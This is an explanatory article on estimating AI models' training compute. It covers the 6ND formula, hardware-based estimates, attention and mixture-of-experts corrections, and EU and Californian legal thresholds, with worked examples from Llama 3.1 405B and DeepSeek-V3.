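# Estimating the training compute of AI models that the 6ND formula does not fit

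## What training compute is and where the 6ND formula comes from

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models of different designs and to forecast what larger models will be able to do. Laws in the European Union and California also impose extra duties on developers whose models took more than a certain number of operations to train.

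Training compute usually has to be estimated, because developers rarely measure it directly. The usual shortcut, 6ND, multiplies the number of parameters in the model (N) by the number of tokens of training data (D), and then by six. It works well for the kind of model that dominated the field when the shortcut came into use around 2020. Many current models are of other kinds, and for those the estimate can be off by a few per cent or by a factor of ten or more, in either direction.

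The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the EU's official instructions for estimating training compute. The guidelines explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the EU's AI Act. An annex describes two methods and applies them to eight small unnamed models, labelled A to H.

### Operations, parameters and tokens

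The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format that allows a fractional part. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed. The two are easy to confuse, especially because press reports often write "FLOPs" for the total. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. One H100 at full speed would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, while ten thousand at half speed would need a little over three weeks. The laws refer to the total number of operations, which is the same in both cases.

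A language model is a neural network, a long chain of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of stored numbers. These stored numbers are the parameters, or weights, and training consists of adjusting them. Tokens are the pieces, typically a short word or part of a longer one, into which software cuts text before the model processes it. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. (The Commission writes P for parameters and keeps N for the number of chips, which can trip up anyone who moves between its guidelines and the research literature.)

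D is the total number of tokens processed in training, so text that a developer runs through the model twice counts twice. The Commission's Model G had 61 billion tokens of training data, but its developer trained on them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

### Deriving the formula

A layer with n inputs and m outputs has m × n weights, arranged in a table W with m rows and n columns. For each token, the layer receives a list x of n numbers and computes y = Wx. Each output is found by multiplying each of the n inputs by its weight and adding the products, which takes n multiplications and n additions (give or take one). All m outputs together cost about 2mn FLOP, or two FLOP per weight. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, for example, has a million weights and costs about two million FLOP per token. The same holds for layers of any shape, so a run through the whole network, called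 the forward pass, costs about 2N FLOP per token.

The forward pass ends with a prediction of the next token. Training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and computes the loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. The backward pass then goes through the layers from last to first and computes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients.

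At each layer the computer starts with the gradient for that layer's outputs, a list g of m numbers, and has to compute two more gradients from it:

- The gradient for the weights determines how to adjust them. The computer multiplies every entry of g by every entry of x, which is mn multiplications, and adds the results to a running total over many tokens, which is mn additions.
- The gradient for the inputs is needed because this layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, and the backward pass cannot continue without it. The computer multiplies g by the same table W with rows and columns exchanged, again mn multiplications and about mn additions.

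Each of them costs 2mn FLOP, the same as the forward pass through that layer. The backward pass therefore costs four FLOP per weight per token, and the two passes together cost six:

2N (forward) + 4N (backward) = 6N FLOP per token

For D tokens the training compute C is then

C ≈ 6 × N × D

This sum leaves out the optimiser, the algorithm that changes the weights after the gradients are ready. The optimiser uses a handful of operations per weight, but it runs only once per batch, and a batch in a large run contains millions of tokens, so it adds almost nothing per token. The sum also leaves out the small operations between the layers, such as rescaling the numbers to keep them within a workable range, because the number of these operations grows with the number of inputs and outputs, m + n, rather than the number of weights, m × n.

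The Commission cites a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling laws for neural language models*, for this formula. The Commission's Model A shows the calculation at its simplest. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. A forward pass takes 7.6 billion FLOP per token and a backward pass takes 15.2 billion, for a total of 22.8 billion. Multiplying this by 3.3 × 10¹² tokens gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Model C has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as Model A, but its training took more compute, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it used 36 trillion tokens.

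### What the formula takes for granted

The Commission offers 6ND only for "some dense large language models" built on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its general rule is to multiply the number of passes made during training by the number of operations in one full forward and backward pass. The guidelines call this an architecture-based estimate. It is meant to count the operations that the model's design and training data imply, and the count comes to 6ND when several conditions hold at once.

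One condition of the 6ND formula is that the model uses every parameter exactly once per token, which is what "dense" means. Some models instead send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. For these, N has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. Using the total overestimates compute, in some designs by more than a factor of ten. If a design runs the same weights several times per token, the formula underestimates compute. Even an ordinary transformer departs slightly from the condition, because it turns each incoming token into a list of numbers by looking up a row in a table, which involves no multiplication. That table is a negligible part of N in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but it can be a noticeable part in one with a few hundred million.

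The derivation also counted only multiplications by weights. A transformer performs other multiplications in attention, which relates each token to the earlier tokens in the text, and the compute these require rises with the length of the text, not with N. The Commission treats this compute as negligible if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Almost any model meets this condition, since one with a billion parameters would meet it with any context shorter than several billion tokens.

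6ND also fits only if all the weights are being trained. Developers often freeze part of a model and train the rest. A frozen layer needs no gradient for its own weights, which saves two of the six FLOP. If no earlier layer is being trained either, the backward pass can stop before it reaches the frozen layer, leaving only the two FLOP of the forward pass. For a model that consists mostly of frozen layers, 6ND can be three times too high.

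Finally, 6ND applies only if each token goes through one forward pass and one backward pass. This is true of ordinary pre-training, in which the model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates answers, and generating a token takes only a forward pass. If the developer discards an answer, its tokens never go through a backward pass. D could then mean either the tokens the model generated or the tokens it learned from, so the estimator has to count the two separately.

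Some of these failures make the estimate too high and others too low, and a single model can have several of them. Correcting only one may make the estimate worse if two errors had been cancelling out.

### Counting from the hardware

The alternative is to ignore the model's design and count what the chips did. A hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

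If the number of chips changed during the run, the Commission has the provider (the company that places the model on the market) apply the formula to each period and add up the results. If the chips were of different types, the provider uses the average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type.

Three of the four numbers are usually in a company's records. Utilisation is the difficult one. Chips do not reach their peak speed over a whole training run: they stand idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, or while engineers repair a fault. The standard measure is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, the share of the chips' peak FLOP/s that goes into operations the model itself requires. For a dense model,

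MFU = 6ND ÷ (number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s)

and for other models the proper count of operations takes the place of 6ND.

MFU counts only the operations that the model itself requires. This matters because engineers commonly save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and having the chips compute them again for the backward pass. If they do this for the whole network, the chips perform about eight FLOP per parameter per token, of which the model requires six. A run with an MFU of 40% then uses about 53% of the chips' peak. The Commission allows providers to leave such recomputation out of the total, so MFU is the right figure for the formula. However, the guidelines use only the term average "GPU utilisation" (GPUs are the type of chip that most developers train on) and do not define it. Common monitoring tools display a percentage under almost the same name,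 but it measures the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. A provider who used it could greatly overestimate the training compute.

Developers who publish an MFU have normally calculated it from an architecture-based count. Putting that MFU back into the hardware formula returns the same count, so the match doesn't confirm the estimate. The two methods are independent checks on each other only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as similar runs on the same chips.

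The Commission's Model H is a language model with one billion parameters. According to its model card, the fact sheet that a developer publishes with a model, training took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The calculation goes as follows:

- 370,000 hours × 3,600 = 1.33 × 10⁹ chip-seconds
- × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 1.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the chips had run at their peak throughout
- × 50% utilisation = 6.59 × 10²³ FLOP

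The Commission gives this as 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The 50% utilisation is an assumption carried over from its Model B, and there is some reason to doubt it. For 6ND to give the same result, a model with one billion parameters would have had to process about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. If Model H had 36 trillion tokens, the highest figure on that list, 6ND would give 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the implied utilisation would be 16%. That would mean either that the chips ran far below half their peak, or that they spent much of their time on something other than passing training tokens through this model, such as running a larger model alongside it. The guidelines do not give the number of tokens, so they don't settle the question, but a provider who had both estimates would want to know why they disagreed before reporting either.

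The utilisation assumption matters even more for Model B, an image generator that took 200,000 hours to train on A100 chips. For this older chip, the Commission uses a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, the result is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40%, an equally ordinary guess, it is 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. One of the EU's legal thresholds, 10²³ FLOP, lies between the two.

### The legal thresholds

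That threshold is the lower of two in the EU. The Commission generally regards a model as a general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's category for broadly capable models, if its training compute is above 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must then draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10²³ FLOP can. The Commission based the figure on the compute developers use to train models of about a billion parameters, with models A to H as evidence. Earlier drafts of the list included several models below 10²³ FLOP, but the Commission removed them because academic groups and non-profits had trained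 them purely for research.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold. Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, and its provider must additionally evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission can also decide to place a model below the threshold in this class. The cumulative total includes compute used for such things as generating synthetic training data, while the lower threshold counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Companies that modify somebody else's model have a relative threshold, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts at more than one third of the original model's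 training compute.

A wrong classification can now be expensive because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

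The United States has no such threshold in federal law, but people in Washington are arguing over one in late 2026. In October, Politico published a draft bill by Anthropic that would class models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, noted that the company had been circulating the text to lawmakers as a discussion draft, and thought it much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

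David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is too low and would burden smaller developers with costs that rich laboratories can easily absorb. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. He seems to be right that the threshold would reach smaller developers. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100 hours at 50% utilisation. At, say, two dollars an hour, that is some 11 million dollars, which a well-funded start-up can pay. Whether the duties would weigh heavily on such a company depends on what the final text requires.

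A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP is so far above all of these thresholds that an estimate wrong by a factor of five would still place it above them. The accuracy of the method matters for models within a small factor of a threshold, and there may be many of those. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months.

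### What the Commission accepts as an estimate

The European Commission describes the architecture-based and the hardware-based approach, but lets providers use any method as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. It allows this margin partly because providers may have to make the estimate before training is complete. It also expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

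The 30% is a share of the reported figure. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true value may be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the estimate still meets the standard. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true value could be on either side of the systemic-risk threshold. Model A, at 7.5 × 10²², is just clear of the lower threshold, since 30% more would bring it to 9.8 × 10²². The same margin can be used to judge whether 6ND is accurate enough. If the formula leaves out a tenth of the operations, a provider can use it without further thought, but if it is off by a factor of two, it does not meet the standard, however carefully the provider documents it.

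The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones because chips can process them about twice as fast. This saves time and money but does not lower the training compute. An architecture-based estimate stays the same, but in a hardware-based estimate the provider has to use the chip's peak speed for the precision used in training. The Model H calculation uses 989 trillion FLOP/s, the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit training, the correct figure would be about twice as high.

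All of this depends on what companies report about themselves. In November 2026, the Future Society and two other civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, objected in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

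The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines and does not appear to have done either. In May 2026, their download page still offered only the version of 18 July 2025.

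The 10²⁵ threshold may change before the method for estimating compute does. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months after that report, Bertuzzi found that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

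## Llama 3.1 405B: a dense model that the formula fits

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense transformer language model that Meta released in July 2024. Today's leading models have probably taken more than twenty times as much compute, but it is still the best model on which to check the formula, because Meta published almost everything an estimator needs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports the number of parameters and tokens, the length of the training texts and the utilisation of the chips. The chip hours are in Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes in the family (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters).

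### Two estimates of the same run

Meta trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, presumably from the same formula. That is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well short of California's 10²⁶. (Meta has until 2 August 2027 to bring the model into line with the AI Act, since the European Commission applies that later deadline to models already on the market in August 2025.)

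For the hardware-based estimate, the model card lists 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s. Meta used up to 16,384 of these chips at once, and with all of them running throughout, training would have taken about 78 days. Meta reports an MFU of 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts. With all 16,384 chips and texts of ordinary length, it was 41%.

- 30.84 million hours × 3,600 = 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
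- × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed
- × 41% = 4.50 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is 19% higher than the 6ND result. It would be 4.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 38% utilisation and 4.72 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 43%.

Lost time probably explains much of the gap. During one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of faulty hardware, and Meta says just over 90% of elapsed time went into useful training. The MFU figures seem to cover only the time when the chips were running. If the hours in the card include the stoppages, up to a tenth of the 4.50 × 10²⁵ operations were never performed, and subtracting that tenth lowers the estimate to about 4.05 × 10²⁵. The hours may also include some fine-tuning, but that would hardly matter. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) guess that supervised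 fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

This is only a partial check on 6ND because the MFU is Meta's own figure, but it also tests the number of tokens. Meta reports about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, and at six FLOP per parameter per token, the chips would have processed 18 trillion tokens in the hours given. Subtracting a tenth for lost time leaves 16.5 trillion, still about 5% more than Meta says it used. One likely reason is that each token requires somewhat more than 6N FLOP.

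### The attention term

The largest computation that 6N leaves out is part of attention. In each layer, the model multiplies a token's numbers by weights to produce three lists called the query, key and value, and the formula includes those multiplications. The model then combines these lists with those of other tokens. This step uses no weights, so N does not reflect it.

Call the width of the model d. This is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, 16,384 in this case. If the context is T tokens long, a forward pass through one layer does two things for each token:

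- It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token in the context, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per pair of tokens and takes 2dT FLOP.
- It multiplies every value by its score and adds the results together, which takes another 2dT FLOP.

That makes 4dT for the forward pass. As with the weights, the backward pass costs twice as much. The total is 12dT per layer, and for a model with L layers

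attention term = 12 × L × d × T FLOP per training token

The chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* gives the same result in matrix notation.

Language models use causal masking, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. In a text of T tokens, the first attends to one token and the last to T, so the average is about T/2 and the attention term falls to 6LdT. The model does not require the masked half of the computation, but whether the chips skip it depends on the software.

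Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and its 6N is 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP per token. At a context of 8,192 tokens, the full attention term is 2.03 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 8% of 6N, and the halved term is 4%. At 131,072 tokens, the full term is 3.25 × 10¹², or 134% of 6N, and the halved term is 67%, so 6ND leaves out a large part of the compute at that length.

Meta did little of its training at that length. It used contexts of 8,192 tokens for nearly all of pre-training and then lengthened them in six stages, over about 800 billion tokens, to reach 131,072. It gave the cost of attention as its reason for not doing so earlier. Suppose that all 800 billion tokens were in texts of the full length:

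- 14.8 trillion tokens × 1.01 × 10¹¹ = 1.50 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 0.8 trillion tokens × 1.62 × 10¹² = 1.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP

About 5% of the tokens account for nearly half of the attention compute. Adding the attention compute to 6ND gives 4.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate 4.06 × 10²⁵, which they describe as about 6% above 6ND. They do not show their calculation, but the close match suggests that they also halved the attention term. Without halving, the total would be 4.35 × 10²⁵, or 15% above 6ND.

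Even 4.07 × 10²⁵ is probably a little high. Most of the six stages must have used contexts shorter than 131,072 tokens. Meta also packed several documents into one sequence and blocked attention between them, so many tokens attended to less text than the sequence length suggests. 6ND also counts the lookup table for incoming tokens, whose two billion parameters are half a per cent of N.

NVIDIA's benchmarking recipe for this model counts attention in full instead of halving the term. It gets 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than 6N per token. One percentage point of that difference arises because NVIDIA's calculation uses 16 groups of attention heads, while Meta's paper lists 8. The full count gives a higher MFU than the halved count, although the chips are equally busy. The Commission's annex doesn't specify which count to use. The choice changes the total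 by 7% for Llama 3.1 405B, but it could change the total by much more for a model trained mainly on long texts.

### Width or number of parameters

The rule for when attention is small enough to ignore comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They approximate the number of parameters in a transformer as N = 12Ld². A forward pass then costs 2N = 24Ld² FLOP per token for the weights and, with the halved term, 2LdT for attention. The ratio of attention to weights is

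2LdT ÷ 24Ld² = T ÷ 12d

so they leave attention out for models in which d is much larger than T/12. The word "much" is important. At d = T/12, attention costs exactly as much as all the weights together, and 6ND gives half the true figure. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens, for which T/12 is 85, and only their very smallest models came anywhere near that.

The European Commission gives this condition in footnote 13 of its guidelines, but uses the number of parameters instead of the width. This is probably a mistake, since the same footnote also refers to a footnote 16, which does not exist.

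For Llama 3.1 405B at a context length T of 131,072 tokens, T/12 is 10,923. The model's width, 16,384, is only 1.5 times T/12, and attention adds 67% to the 6ND estimate. The number of parameters is 37 million times T/12, so the Commission's wording would wrongly imply that attention is negligible.

Narrower models reach the limit at shorter context lengths. The table uses the layer counts, widths and parameter counts from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and the halved attention term. Its last column gives the context length at which training compute would exceed 6ND by 30%, the most that the Commission's margin allows, if the training texts were that long throughout.

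| Model | Width | Added at 8,192 tokens | Added at 131,072 tokens | Context at which 30% is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 13% | 215% | 18,000 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 8% | 123% | 32,000 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 4% | 67% | 59,000 tokens |

Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers come to train mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens. That threshold seems too high for all three of these models, and five times too high for the smallest. The error depends on the average sequence length over the whole run, so a short final stage on long texts, like Meta's, adds little.

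A provider who relied on footnote 13 could end up in the wrong legal class. For a model with the shape of Llama 3.1 70B, trained on 12 trillion tokens entirely in texts of 131,072 tokens, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the systemic-risk threshold. Including attention gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The footnote would be a weak defence, because the 30% margin applies whichever formula the provider uses.

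### When the two methods disagree

The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ by 19%, which is less than usual. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models, using data from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The R² between them was 0.897, where 1 would mean that one estimate predicts the other perfectly. A high R² mainly shows that both methods rank small and large models in the same order. It can be high even if the two estimates for any one model differ by a factor of two, because compute varies by factors of a thousand across models.

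The study proposes requiring providers to report both estimates and comparing the average of the two with the threshold. The body of the study uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product. If the estimates are a and 1.4a, their geometric mean is 1.18a, so both are within about 18% of it. The annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is twice the product divided by the sum and lies closer to the lower estimate. For these estimates it is 1.17a, so the choice makes no practical difference. If the estimates are a and 10a, however, the geometric mean is 3.2a and the harmonic mean is 1.8a. The study justifies only the geometric mean, on the ground that it treats both estimates alike, so that is presumably the intended one.

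Reporting both numbers seems clearly useful, because a regulator can see from a large gap that something is missing from one of them. Under the paper's proposal, a gap of more than ten times would be treated as evidence of non-compliance. Averaging the two numbers is harder to defend. The 18% is the distance from each estimate to their midpoint, and the true value may not be near that midpoint. If a provider has left attention out of one estimate, the remedy is to add it back, since averaging would leave half of the error in the result. The paper nevertheless rounds the 18% up to 20% and proposes that providers need not track in detail any operations that together make up less than that share of the total.

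The Commission did not adopt dual reporting, and its 30% margin does not require the methods to agree, even though they differ by 40% on average. Suppose that two companies train identical models and one reports *a* while the other reports 1.4*a*. If the true value is 1.2*a*, both reports are within the margin. If it is 1.4*a*, the first company's report is too low to be within the margin, because the true value is 40% above it. If it is *a*, the second company's report is still within the margin, because the true value is only 29% below it. Because the margin is a percentage of the reported number, it allows larger overestimates than underestimates.

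Two acceptable estimates of the same model's training compute can therefore differ by at most a factor of 1.86 (1.3 ÷ 0.7). A provider who calculates both and finds a larger gap knows that at least one is outside the margin, even without knowing the true compute. The ratio between the estimates averages 1.4 across the 23 models, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so it probably exceeds 1.86 for several of them.

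Estimates from 6ND and from chip hours also disagree for the smaller Llama 3.1 models. For the 8B model, Meta lists 1.46 million chip hours and just over 15 trillion tokens. At the 405B model's 41% utilisation, the chip hours give 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the 7.2 × 10²³ from 6ND. Both estimates are between 10²³ and 10²⁵, so they put the model in the same regulatory class. For the 70B model, 6ND gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, or about 7.2 × 10²⁴ with attention if Meta used the same mix of context lengths as for the 405B model. The 7.0 million chip hours, at the same 41% utilisation, give 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the systemic-risk threshold. The geometric mean of the 6ND and chip-hour estimates is 8.0 × 10²⁴, which would put the model below the threshold.

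The 41% is a borrowed figure, because Meta published no MFU for the smaller models. For 6ND to be right, the 70B run would have needed an overall utilisation of 25%, which is low but within the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical. The hours might also include work other than the final training run. Resolving the discrepancy would require Meta's logs. Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size are tolerable because compute thresholds distinguish models by factors of ten. That may be good enough for a regulator looking for the most advanced models, but it is little help to a company whose two estimates fall on either side of a threshold.

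## DeepSeek-V3 and MAI-Base-1: mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the N in 6ND could mean all the parameters or only the ones a token uses. For DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, the two readings give compute estimates that differ by a factor of 18, and the EU's systemic-risk threshold lies between them. For MAI-Base-1, which Microsoft AI describes in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the estimates differ by a factor of 28. DeepSeek (2024) published DeepSeek-V3's layer sizes, number of training tokens and chip hours, so an outsider can check both the operation count and the hardware estimate.

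### Routing and active parameters

Each transformer layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. In some or most layers, a mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller blocks called experts. A router selects which experts process each token.

In each of DeepSeek-V3's expert layers, a small table of weights called the router is used to score 256 experts for each token. The table has a separate list of 7,168 weights for each expert, and the model multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers by each list to get the scores. The token then goes through the eight experts with the highest scores (after a small correction that keeps the load even), and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Every token also goes through one shared expert.

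Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or 44 million weights in all. The model has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. The figures in the table below are calculated from these and the other published layer sizes, except the figure for the first three feed-forward blocks, which is what remains after subtracting the others from the 671 billion total.

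| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | All parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention weights | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Feed-forward blocks of the first three layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Input table | 0.9 | 0 |
| Output table | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 671.0 | 36.6 |

DeepSeek rounds the active count to 37 billion. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the two readings of 6ND are

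6 × 6.71 × 10¹¹ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 5.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP (all parameters)

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP (active parameters)

Counting all parameters gives a result six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, while counting only active parameters gives a third of the threshold. The active count is the right one, because an expert performs no operations on tokens that aren't routed to it, in either the forward or the backward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills in its database, also uses only active parameters.

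Multiplying the total parameter count by the share of routed experts in use underestimates the active parameters, because every token also uses attention, the shared experts and the output table. For DeepSeek-V3, this method gives 8/256 of 671 billion, or 21 billion, which is more than 40% too low.

The active count may understate what a model can do, which matters if compute thresholds are meant to identify the most advanced models, the purpose for which Erben and colleagues defend them. Experts that a token doesn't use still add to what the model can store. Microsoft measured this effect on smaller models, always with eight experts in use. A model with 256 experts needed about 19% more training compute to match one with 512, and 35% more to match one with 1,024. These gains are far smaller than the factor of 18 that counting every expert would add. The legal thresholds are also defined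 in operations, not directly in terms of capability.

### What the active count misses

The router and the two token tables are easy to account for. The router scores all 256 experts even though only eight run, but its weights make up just 0.3% of the active count. The output table, which turns the model's last list of numbers into a score for every possible next token, involves multiplication, unlike the input table. DeepSeek's 37 billion seems to leave out the input table, since including it would give 37.6 billion. Some models use one table for both purposes, in which case it is counted once.

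Attention is a larger omission. DeepSeek trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, half as long as those for most of Llama 3.1 405B's training, yet the attention term adds 14% to the weights' share instead of 4%. The reason is that DeepSeek-V3's attention is at least as wide as Llama's, while its active weights are a tenth as numerous. Each of its 128 attention heads compares queries and keys of 192 numbers and adds up values of 128 numbers. With an average of 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to, and three times the forward cost for the two passes together, that is

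3 × 61 layers × 2 × 128 × (192 + 128) × 2,048 = 3.07 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

Putting the model's width of 7,168 into the formula for Llama would give only about a third of this. The weights take 6 × 36.6 billion, or 2.20 × 10¹¹ FLOP, bringing the total to 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues, gives the same figure, 250 billion.

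That figure leaves out a module used mainly for training. DeepSeek-V3 learns to predict both the next token and the one after it, using an extra layer and a second pass through the output table. The published parameter counts exclude this layer, and users can discard it after training, but its errors feed back into the main model during training. If the layer contains experts like most of the others, the module uses about 1.6 billion parameters per token, more than half of them in the output table, and adds about 10 billion FLOP per token.

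The total is then about 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 3.86 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then lengthened the context in two stages of about 63 billion tokens each, which added roughly 10²³ FLOP. The result, 3.96 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is 20% above the 6ND figure with active parameters. A provider who reported the 6ND figure would still be within the Commission's 30% margin.

Padding and dropped tokens complicate the operation count for some other models. Many training programs give each expert a fixed number of slots per batch. If too many tokens choose the same expert, the surplus tokens skip it, so the model performs fewer operations than the active parameter count implies. If too few choose it, the software fills the empty slots with zeros, and the chips do unnecessary arithmetic. An early version of Microsoft's model gave each expert room for twice its average share, so about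 half the slots held padding. An operation count should exclude padding, as it excludes recomputation, but a counter that recorded everything the chips did would include it. DeepSeek-V3 and MAI-Base-1 dropped no tokens. MAI-Base-1's software avoids this by adjusting to the number of tokens each expert receives.

The number of experts can also vary. If it varies from layer to layer, the estimator has to add up the layers one by one, as in the table. If it varies from token to token, the relevant number is the average over the whole run, which only the developer's logs can show. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's layer sizes and an average of k routed experts per token, the active count in billions would be

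N = 16.2 + 2.55 × k

With k = 8 this gives 36.6. Adding or removing one expert changes the count by 7%, so the average would have to be off by about four experts for that error alone to reach the 30% margin.

All of this assumes the developer trained the whole model from scratch. If the developer assembled it from already-trained experts, the compute used to train those experts may count as well.

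### Chip hours and the choice of peak speed

DeepSeek trained on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same peak speed. DeepSeek lists 2.664 million chip hours for pre-training:

- 2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds
- × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 9.48 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the 16-bit peak
- × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 1.90 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the 8-bit peak

The 6ND estimate of 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 35% of what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak and 17% of what they could have done at their 8-bit peak.

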